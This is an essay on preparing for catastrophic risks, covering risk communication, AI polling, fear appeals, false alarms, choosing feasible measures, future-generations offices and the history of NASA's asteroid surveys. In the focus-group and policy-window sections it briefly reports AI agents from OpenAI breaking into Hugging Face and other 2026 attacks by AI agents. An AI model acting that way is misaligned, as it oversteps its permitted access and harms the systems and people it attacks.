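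Deadlines also have little effect if nothing happens when people miss them. A senior official told the Inquiry in 2023 that the Cabinet Office had been directly involved in at least 32 civil emergencies since 2009. That is more than two a year, so a two-year preparedness project will usually overlap with four or five. Moving staff to each emergency may be the right decision, but the project can fail if it keeps losing them. The remedy is to reserve a few people for the project whom nobody may reassign.

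Staff turnover then removes the people who remember what was unfinished. If a fifth of an office leaves every year, the share of the original staff left after seven years is

*0.8<sup>7</sup> ≈ 21%*

Seven years after the 2009 swine flu pandemic, evaluators of Exercise Cygnus found that some local organisations relied on memories of the pandemic that were "currently being lost". Written reports help only if people can find them, and the Local Government Association, which represents English and Welsh councils, obtained the Cygnus report in 2020 through another body's legal action and did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about quarantine earlier would have changed local planning.

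Voters and ministers seldom see good preparation at work, and after a false alarm like the one in 1976 it can look like waste. An exercise can reveal a weakness before it causes deaths. But exercises are easy to count, and the Inquiry found that governments had come to treat holding exercises and writing reports as achievements in themselves. A better measure would be whether the next exercise reveals the same faults. Between 2003 and 2016, British exercises repeatedly revealed problems with testing, isolation, border controls and hospital capacity.

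## Telling people about a catastrophic risk

Sometimes people fail to prepare because nobody told them something they needed to know, as when the association for English and Welsh councils went years without hearing of Exercise Alice. Many experts assume that the public fails to act for the same reason. This is the *information-deficit* assumption, that people would support measures against a danger if they knew the facts about it.

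Polling on AI offers little support for the idea that telling people about a catastrophic risk makes them prioritize it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely, left AI off the list despite believing this. Another warning that AI is dangerous would tell these voters nothing new.

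People who know the facts may also reject a warning because they weigh those facts differently. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines why people reject the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, which 36% of those who disagreed mentioned, was that other priorities, often climate change, mattered more.

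People seem to respond more to information about a measure than to information about the danger, at least when they already accept that there is a problem. In the climate surveys by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, only the video about the measures did much to raise support for them, and the Brazilian mayors acted once they heard of a measure that worked.

### Getting noticed and being believed

A warning cannot persuade people who have not noticed it, and people can miss even dramatic events. The research firm Engagious held focus groups with American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Most participants had not heard of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

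The first round of groups heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks from AI because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack, and participants stopped dismissing the danger as scaremongering. A real example also makes a danger easier to recall, and people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall it. But the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds and gives no sample sizes, so the groups are only suggestive evidence that describing an incident is more convincing than citing executives' warnings.

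### Making a danger feel relevant

A person can believe that a danger is real and still see it as somebody else's problem. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to change this in *The As-If Machine* with a program that helps people write a story about their own lives after a disaster. The program asks about their circumstances, invents the start of an event that would affect them, and suggests the next few words whenever they pause. Some participants used it to write about the danger. Others read an expert's story about the same danger, or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

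One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and the other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In both, writing the story made the issue feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Compared with the expert's story, the program raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations but support for science funding by only 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, its effect on support for science funding was too small to distinguish from zero.

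Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less. In the science experiment, attitudes changed mainly among people who knew little about the issue. Engineered pathogens are probably more like satellites than like science funding, since few people have taken sides on them. A warning that feels personal may therefore work best before an issue becomes partisan.

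### Fear and something to do about it

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat and, usually, a way to avoid it. The leading theory of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that frightened people may try to control either the danger or the fear. They tend to deal with the danger if they think the recommended action works (*response efficacy*) and that they can carry it out (*self-efficacy*). Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for instance by avoiding the message, rejecting it or playing down the threat. In 1953 the psychologists Janis and Feshbach had already described audiences who stopped paying attention to a frightening message, turned against the speaker or denied that the threat mattered, according to *Appeal to fear in health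 care*.

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether fear appeals work. The largest meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received the frightening message would score higher than about 61% of those who did not. The effect was larger when the message also told people that they could protect themselves. *Appealing to Fear* found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

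*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used stricter criteria and reached a less favourable conclusion. It included only experiments that varied both the threat and the efficacy of the action, and that measured behaviour instead of intentions. In the few studies that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations if people had an effective action they could take, and had no reliable effect if they did not. Together, the two analyses suggest that fear without a feasible action is more likely to achieve nothing than to make matters worse.

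Another approach is to stress the benefits of acting. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants in which messages about gains were very slightly more persuasive than messages about losses, with a correlation of about 0.03. Messages about losses do not necessarily frighten people, so this result may not apply to appeals to fear.

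Most of this research concerns health, where the listener can usually act alone by getting vaccinated or giving up smoking, but a citizen cannot build a national stockpile or audit an AI model. Citizens have to act politically instead, for example by asking a representative to vote for a particular bill, and many people doubt that this does any good. Someone giving a warning can address this doubt by citing field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents changed how legislators voted.

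### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Estimates of catastrophic risk are uncertain, and experts may fear that saying so will make them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested this on 10,519 people. Some read a current Covid-19 statistic as a single number, and others read it with a numerical range. The range made people trust the number slightly less but did not affect their trust in the source.

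Experts do not seem to need to communicate uncertainty differently when a subject is contested. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments that included climate change and immigration. People's prior beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

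Average reactions to a range can hide the people who react badly. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, reports that 25% to 49% of participants in several studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The ranges for catastrophes are also far wider than those for current case numbers. If one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% and another at 0.1%, an official may reasonably wonder whether either knows anything about the risk.

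Experts who can give only a wide range for the chance of a catastrophe can make it more useful by saying where in the range their advice would change. In the earlier example, a six-month supply of masks costs $2.5 million per death prevented if the chance of a severe outbreak is 10%, and $25 million if it is 1%. A ministry that values preventing a death at $14 million should buy the masks if the chance is above about 1.8%. It then only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure, which is easier than picking a figure between 1% and 10%.

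### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Some critics say that warnings about AI's existential risks distract people from damage AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing social biases. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

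Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than existential ones throughout. In the second experiment, though, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. This result fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. The correction was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and even if none of them were true, one would expect three or four to look significant at the usual 5% level.

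The experiments are good evidence that one kind of worry does not push out another in a reader's mind. They cannot rule out that one risk draws attention away from another inside institutions, where time and money are limited. For example, a committee that holds hearings on extinction has less time for hearings on discrimination by algorithms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question.

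### An audience that already agreed

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, its co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out the argument and raising objections, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

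The share of respondents who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% before the event to 96% afterwards, a net change of two people. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answering a similar question gave a median estimate of 5%.

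The study can show little about how the talk would affect people who disagree, because the audience had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title and only about six people in the sample disagreed. Without a control group, it also cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the wish to be polite to a speaker still in the room. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both the self-selection and the social pressure. Their most interesting result is that, of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The difference could mean that experts knew the counterarguments, but it rests on very few people.

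### Comparing messages about AI

A message test can reach people who would never attend such a talk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

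Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, conclude that campaigners should not lead with extinction. They argue partly from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive. This is the weaker part of their case, because many laboratories jointly tried to reproduce a classic finding of the theory and failed. The ranking is better evidence, but it shows only which messages people prefer. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did change what people believed, so a message can rank last and still have an effect.

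Jobs were the winning theme, but people in focus groups rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics. They cared deeply about jobs, yet often thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaign about jobs might also win support for retraining schemes but none for testing dangerous AI models.

Other experiments compare tones. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans, done for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Participants read a frightening article about existential risk from AI, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce it, a mixture, or nothing. The frightening article did most to raise people's estimates of the risk and their support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles raised support for a federal regulator, with no significant difference between them. The hopeful article did at least as well as the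 frightening one on this measure, apparently because its readers found it more credible and expected regulation to work better. Johanna calls the work "highly imperfect", and each tone had only one article, so other differences between the articles could explain the results. The results still fit research on fear appeals, in which frightening messages work better when people think something can be done.

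The conservatives in Engagious's focus groups also accepted specific rules, such as a duty to report incidents, more readily than "more regulation". Participants in the first round had supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. If that is typical, advocates of incident reporting don't need to convince anyone that extinction is likely.

Opponents of regulation can also use messages to change public opinion. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that favourable messages about AI's effects on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. A warning that works in an experiment, where nobody argues against it, may work less well in a campaign.

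### One recommendation for two readers

A message that fails with voters may succeed with legislators. The opinion piece *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* advises against using the danger of extinction with the public, but says that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. ControlAI presumably spoke to many of them in person and asked for something within their power, which may have mattered more than the message itself.

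People in different roles also need different facts. A voter wants to know what a measure would do and cost, and how to support it. A legislator's aide, who may have a minute to brief the member, needs to know which vote is coming and who will object. A finance ministry needs to know the full cost, the alternatives and what would happen if the forecast is wrong. An agency head needs to know whether the law already permits the measure and which staff would carry it out.

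Take the six-month supply of masks again, and suppose the country has 20 million households. A note to voters could read:

> There is about a one in ten chance of a severe outbreak in the next ten years. Our hospitals would run out of protective masks within three weeks. A six-month supply would cost each household about $2.50 a year. Parliament votes on the health budget in March, and your representative can tell you whether the masks are in it.

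The finance ministry could receive this version:

> We request $50 million a year for ten years, which includes replacing expired masks. If the chance of a severe outbreak is 10%, the supply would prevent 200 deaths on average, at a cost of $2.5 million each. If the chance is 1%, the cost rises to $25 million per death prevented, and a standby contract with a factory may be better value. Funding for only one year would leave us with expired masks.

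Both notes give the same probability, as they should, because a journalist or an opponent may compare them. The note for the ministry also avoids the vague word "preparedness".

### False alarms

An honest warning about an unlikely disaster will usually look wrong afterwards, as the American swine flu warning of 1976 did. Suppose that evacuating a town costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if a flood came. If *p* is the chance of a flood, *C* the cost of acting and *L* the loss that acting prevents, the town should evacuate when

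*p > C / L*

Suppose an evacuation is justified whenever the chance of a flood is at least 5%. If officials order one each time the chance is exactly 5%, they will be right to do so, but on average no flood will come 19 times out of 20. Residents may conclude that the officials exaggerate.

The best evidence on whether this "cry wolf" effect exists comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared places with different false-alarm rates and found that where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than expected. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they would take shelter.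 People also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Deaths are a more reliable measure than what people say they would do, but places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

Forecasters limit the damage from false alarms partly by warning fewer people. In 2007 the US National Weather Service began issuing tornado warnings for the area around a storm's path instead of for whole counties. It also issues a "watch" when conditions could produce a tornado and a "warning" when one is on the ground or imminent.

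Stating the probability also helps. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice, but including the chance of frost in the advice made them follow it more often and make better decisions.

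Experts on catastrophes have fewer chances to earn trust than tornado forecasters do. Residents of a tornado region can learn from dozens of warnings, but few people live through more than a handful of pandemic alarms. Even if an expert correctly gives ten independent dangers a 10% chance each, there is a 35% chance that none of them happens. One remedy is to forecast smaller events too, such as how many people a new virus will infect by the end of the month, and to publish how the forecasts turned out.

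### How long persuasion lasts and what people do

Most experiments on warnings measure opinion within minutes of the warning. *Paper summary*, which covers ten surveys of 50 people each, reports that articles and videos about AI raised the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 13.5% to 20.3%. The researchers did not check whether the change lasted, though they cite earlier work in which about half of such effects did.

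Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* that reading a single opinion article moved people's views on its subject by about half a point on a 7-point scale, and that a change was still there when they surveyed participants again a month later. The articles also persuaded policy professionals, though slightly less than the general public. None of the articles concerned a catastrophe, and a month is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law.

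Even a lasting change of mind may not lead to action. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, analysed 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour by only 0.36. Evidence on behaviour is scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study adding fear to the information made no difference.

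A campaign may not need many people to act. Suppose 10,000 people in a district read a warning, one in ten changes their mind, half of those still hold the new view a month later, and one in ten of that half calls their representative. The representative gets 50 calls, which is about as many as it took to change legislators' votes in the field experiments. But there may be no calls if the warning does not say which bill to call about.

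## Fitting measures to the people who must carry them out

A representative who gets 50 calls about a bill may still vote against it because it costs too much or because a committee chair opposes it. Advisers can then explain the danger better or recommend a different measure. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, favours the second course and advises experts to find out what the people who could act already care about, then look for measures that fit those concerns.

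Baum agrees with longtermists that the distant future matters greatly, but he doubts that this argument moves many people. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved 20 years later by 25% a year. At that rate, saving one life now counts as much as saving about 87 lives in 20 years. Barnfield's British respondents seem to have been much more patient, so the figure may be extreme. Baum's case doesn't depend on that figure. Almost every catastrophe he lists could happen soon, so people alive today have their own reasons to prevent it. He thinks people could probably reduce a large majority of the total risk without caring about the distant future at all. He has no calculation to support this, and says researchers should attempt one.

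### When a weaker measure does more good

Let *R* be the share of a risk that a measure would remove if a government carried it out, and *q* the chance that the government does so. Then

*expected effect = R × q*

*q* is the chance that the measure gets through every step from attention to upkeep, so it can be small even if the measure would probably get through each step taken alone.

The table compares two measures against laboratory accidents, with invented figures.

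| Measure | Share of the risk removed | Chance of being carried out | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide ban on the most dangerous experiments | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Safety inspections as a condition of existing research grants | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

The ban would remove eight times as much of the risk as the inspections, but the inspections have three times the expected effect because they are more likely to be put into practice. The ban would have the larger expected effect only if its chance of being put into practice were above 6.25%.

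An adviser deciding what to campaign for also has to ask how much the campaign would change *q*. Research funders might introduce inspections without outside pressure. If a campaign raised the chance of inspections from 50% to 55%, it would remove 0.25% of the risk on average. If the same effort raised the chance of the ban from 2% to 4%, it would remove 0.8%. Campaigning for a measure that is likely to happen anyway can therefore be a poor use of an adviser's time.

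### The case against easy measures

Advisers who recommend only what officials find agreeable may leave the main danger untouched. Baum himself lists measures that would require large sacrifices, such as a high carbon tax, giving up a dangerous technology, or keeping the populations of whole islands in permanent quarantine. If only such a sacrifice would remove most of a risk, more agreeable measures will not be enough, though a minister could cite them as proof that the government had acted.

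An easy measure can also make people less willing to take a harder one, which matters most when the harder one had a real chance of being adopted. Suppose that introducing the inspections halves the ban's chance of adoption. If that chance was 2%, halving it gives up an expected 0.4% reduction in the risk, far less than the 5% that the inspections remove. If it was 30%, the expected loss is 6%, and the inspections do more harm than good.

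Baum replies that easy measures should come first but that costly ones may still be necessary. He would argue for the costly ones by appealing to the distant future after all, since it inspires some people. He is more critical of research on measures that nobody adopts. He notes that economists spent decades calculating the best carbon tax while most of the world had none. But governments that later put a price on carbon could use that work, so studying an unpopular measure is not always a waste.

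The reply works less well for AI, because the measure with the large side benefit depends on first solving the original problem. Baum mentions one attractive option, building AI that is friendly to humanity, which could also help with other problems. But he says its builders must be confident of success, and experts disagree about whether they can be.

Advisers may also misjudge what is feasible. American politicians badly underestimated public support for background checks on gun sales, and an adviser who made the same mistake would drop measures that could pass. It helps to give the minister *R* and *q* separately. If the advice covers only inspections, the minister can't try to improve the chances of a ban that would do eight times as much but is unlikely to pass this year.

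### Benefits that people already value

Climate researchers call the benefits of a measure besides its main goal *co-benefits*. Baum cites a study by the consulting firm McKinsey that found many cuts in greenhouse gas emissions would save money for those who make them, especially through more efficient buildings and transport. Pandemic preparedness also has co-benefits. Health services respond to outbreaks of every size, so a government can improve them without first settling how bad the worst pandemic could be.

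A plan for better ventilation in schools might cost $50 million a year and prevent $45 million of harm from ordinary colds and influenza and, on average, $10 million of harm from pandemics. Neither benefit alone would justify the plan, but together they would exceed its cost by $5 million. If a sceptical finance minister halved the estimate for pandemics, the plan would still break even.

Talking about side benefits may achieve little by itself. In survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientists Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found that arguments about jobs or health did no more to raise support for climate policy than the usual argument about climate risk. But these experiments tested what people say after reading a paragraph. A household whose heating bill falls benefits whether or not it has heard the argument, so side benefits probably help more when they are built into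 a measure than when they are used to advertise it.

The side benefit can also determine a measure's design. Baum points out that food stocks and refuges help in small disasters as well as global ones. But a town preparing for hurricanes needs only a week or two of food, while surviving after dust has blocked the sun could take years' worth. If officials buy only enough for a hurricane, the town remains almost as vulnerable to the larger disaster as before.

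### Work that an agency already does

Disaster planners often build protection into tasks an organisation already performs, a practice they call *mainstreaming*. In Baum's example, a coastal town reduces storm surge damage through its ordinary planning process instead of a separate programme. He suggests that refuges in space, which critics consider too expensive, could be added to missions that governments plan for science or prestige.

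The best evidence for this method comes from DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, who found that American cities were more likely to change a message they already sent than to introduce a new one. Rewording a letter is a very small reform, but larger measures should also benefit from building on an existing routine.

Mainstreaming requires an agency with a suitable routine. Livermore (2022) observes in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that many American agencies share responsibility for climate policy and pandemics, but that it was hard to name even a default agency for advanced AI and bioengineering. An agency may also change a new task to fit its existing work, as British officials did when they planned for influenza and neglected other diseases.

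### Preparing for a policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon described in the 1980s how measures get onto the agenda in Washington. Officials notice problems, specialists work out solutions, and the political mood changes, largely independently of one another. When a problem, a solution and a favourable mood coincide, a *policy window* opens and a measure can pass. The window rarely stays open long. If attention lasts six months after a disaster and a bill takes nine months to draft, only advisers who started before the disaster will finish in time.

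The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters affect what Congress discusses. After earthquakes, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation. No comparable group existed for hurricanes in the period he studied, and Congress mostly discussed relief after them. Both kinds of disaster draw attention, but someone has to direct that attention towards a measure.

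By the time the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had argued for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills. Legislators therefore had earlier bills to work from, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. This fits Kingdon's account, though people remember disasters better when they led to laws. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 led to several new bills within months but no federal law by early December.

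Some catastrophes might leave nobody to legislate, so advisers have to make their case after smaller disasters and near misses. People tend to respond to these by preparing for an event of the same size. Money for preparedness usually falls as attention fades, so a bill drafted in advance should include funding for later years.

### Offices for future generations

A standing duty to act would make advisers less dependent on a crisis. Some countries have tried to create one by appointing an official to speak for people who cannot yet vote. Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, led by a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from public bodies. He could also ask for time to comment on bills, which in practice let him delay legislation. Members of parliament complained about the cost and the interference. When Shoham's term ended in 2006,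 they appointed no successor, and parliament later repealed the law.

Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner in 2008 who could investigate complaints and intervene against environmental damage. When a new constitution took effect in 2012, the commissioner became a deputy to the general ombudsman, with fewer independent powers. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016. Welsh public bodies must respond to the commissioner's recommendations but can reject them if they give reasons.

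The two stronger offices lasted only a few years in their original form, while the weaker one survives. A simple calculation shows why a founder might prefer a weak office. If an office does *b* units of good a year and has a chance *a* of being abolished each year, then

*expected total = b / a*

On average, an office that does 10 units of good a year with a 20% annual chance of abolition would do 50 units in total, while one that does 2 units a year with a 2% chance would do 100. Three offices are too few to establish that power shortens an office's life, and Hungary weakened its commissioner as part of a much wider constitutional change. All three worked mainly on the environment and sustainable development, so they provide little evidence about pandemics or war.

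### Livermore's Catastrophic Risk Review

Livermore would give the duty to an existing White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews the costs and benefits of rules that American agencies propose. When an agency proposes nothing, OIRA has nothing to review. Courts add to the imbalance, since they often strike down new rules but rarely order an agency to write one. Livermore argues that this system can restrain agencies from regulating too much, but that governments usually make catastrophic risks worse by doing too little.

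In his proposal, OIRA would lead a group of agencies that lists catastrophic risks, invites public comment and looks for measures whose benefits exceed their costs. These could include regulations, research funding and requests for new laws. The group would first work through the backlog of neglected risks and then update its list regularly.

OIRA has prompted agencies to act before. Under President George W. Bush, it sent a dozen public "prompt letters", each asking an agency to consider a particular action. Livermore thinks the most successful one urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with trans fat labels on food. Under President Obama, agencies had to re-examine their existing rules and identified several hundred changes with projected net savings of billions of dollars. Livermore concedes that neither effort had overwhelming results and that both may have taken staff away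 from better projects.

Trans fat was also an easier subject than a pandemic, because researchers could count heart disease cases. A cost-benefit review requires agencies to put a value on lives, which the Environmental Protection Agency no longer does for some air pollution rules. OIRA is short of staff, so Livermore wants Congress to pay for more. Unless Congress also writes the review into law, a new president could end it without a vote in Congress.

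### How asteroid defence began

Asteroid defence has used all of these methods. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid about 10 km wide had wiped out the dinosaurs. Astronomers began to ask how many other large objects might hit the Earth. In 1992 a NASA working group recommended a network of six new telescopes to find them, but governments did not pay for it.

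In July 1994, more than 20 pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter over about a week. Astronomers had predicted the collision a year earlier, so telescopes around the world were watching. Some pieces left dark marks as wide as the Earth. The collision harmed nobody, but it let people see an event they had known only from theory. That same week, a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA to plan a survey, and a group of astronomers already had a proposal.

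In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 1 km wide within ten years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits come close to Earth's. One of the most productive early surveys used telescopes designed for the Air Force to track satellites, so astronomers could start without a new network. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) reported that NASA was close to the goal by 2009, and NASA later met it.

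An asteroid survey shows whether an impact is coming, early enough to do something about it, but does not itself deflect any asteroid. Baum notes that the search has greatly reduced estimates of the risk of a large impact over the next century or so, because astronomers have calculated the orbits of most large asteroids and found none on a collision course.

### The deadline NASA missed

In 2005 Congress set the harder goal of finding, by 2020, 90% of the objects at least 140 metres wide. An object of 140 metres could devastate a region but would probably not cause a global catastrophe. It is also much harder to see than a 1 km asteroid, which reflects about 50 times as much sunlight when made of the same material and at the same distance.

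NASA had found about 24% of these objects by 2014. *On the Need for a Near-Earth Object Characterization Constellation in Low-Earth Orbit* (Golovich, 2023) puts the share at roughly 35% at the deadline. By April 2025 it was about 45%, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The National Academies had warned in a 2010 report that NASA could not meet the deadline with its existing equipment and that Congress had provided no specific funding for the task. NASA was then spending $4 million a year on surveys, SpaceNews reported.

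NASA also assigned few people to the work. In 2014 one full-time official oversaw the whole programme. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* reports that a 2014 audit gave NASA officials the justification they needed to create a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. The new office had wider responsibilities, but in May 2025 it again had just one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor and some part-time staff.

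### A deflection test and a telescope

NASA has meanwhile shown that it can move an asteroid. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that posed no danger to the Earth. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, and the collision shortened each orbit by about half an hour. NASA had defined success as a change of more than 73 seconds. The test involved only one asteroid, and more solid or more loosely packed ones may react differently. Deflection also requires years of warning, so it depends on the survey.

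To finish the survey, NASA is building a space telescope called NEO Surveyor. It will detect asteroids' heat instead of reflected light, which helps it find dark objects and those that appear close to the Sun. A shortage of money delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. A delay can make a project more expensive because NASA has to keep paying its engineers for longer.

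According to GAO, the telescope was still within that budget in July 2026 and due for launch by June 2028. But it had little money in reserve, faulty detectors had used up spare time in the schedule, and the chamber for testing it in space-like conditions was late. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives September 2027 as the planned launch date.

The project's leader told Congress that the telescope would let NASA reach the 90% goal within 10 to 12 years, compared with at least 30 years without it, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025). A launch in June 2028 would mean reaching the goal between 2038 and 2040, about two decades late. When its inspector general reviewed the programme in 2025, NASA had no later mission planned for finding or deflecting asteroids and expected funding to drop sharply after 2027.

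A recent asteroid scare tested the arrangements for raising the alarm. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, which is 40 to 90 metres wide, and by 18 February 2025 they put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%. A few days later, new observations all but ruled out a collision. The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) reports that once the chance passed 1%, NASA notified other agencies and international groups under a formal procedure it had never used before. The procedure worked even though some American officials had been in their jobs for only weeks. Even after the scare, the administration's next budget request proposed ending a mission to the asteroid Apophis, which will pass close to the Earth in 2029.

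### Which other risks are like asteroids

In a 2023 Pew Research Center poll, 60% of Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 12% for sending people to the Moon. Nobody profits from asteroid impacts or campaigns against preventing them. Yet planetary defence received less than 1% of NASA's budget in 2024, which suggests that popularity and a lack of opponents are enough to get a cheap measure funded but not an expensive one.

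The table sets the two asteroid surveys beside measures against other risks.

| Measure | Cost to the government | Organised opponents | A willing agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding asteroids over 1 km | A few million dollars a year | None | NASA, pushed by astronomers |
| NEO Surveyor | $1.6 billion | None, but other missions compete for the money | NASA, with few staff for it |
| Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens | Moderate | Few | Public health agencies |
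| Audits of frontier AI | Low if companies pay | Some AI companies and investors | No American agency with a settled duty |
| Deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions | High | Fossil fuel producers and some consumers | Environment agencies with limited powers |

Monitoring wastewater is the measure most like the asteroid surveys. It fits the work of existing laboratories and helps track ordinary diseases between pandemics. One country can also benefit from it without waiting for others, just as the United States could afford to search for asteroids for the whole world. But the monitoring can never be finished, because new pathogens keep appearing, whereas astronomers can predict an asteroid's path for decades once they know its orbit.

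AI audits cost the government little, but they have opponents that an asteroid telescope does not. Their supporters could begin with a smaller measure that would meet less opposition, such as a duty to report serious incidents. Congress did something similar with asteroids, asking for a survey of the large objects first and of the smaller ones seven years later. That order made sense because the first survey covered the objects that could cause a global catastrophe, while the second, which missed its deadline, mostly concerns regional disasters. Incident reports, by contrast, would mostly record smaller failures, and a company could comply fully while building a system that nobody knows how to control.
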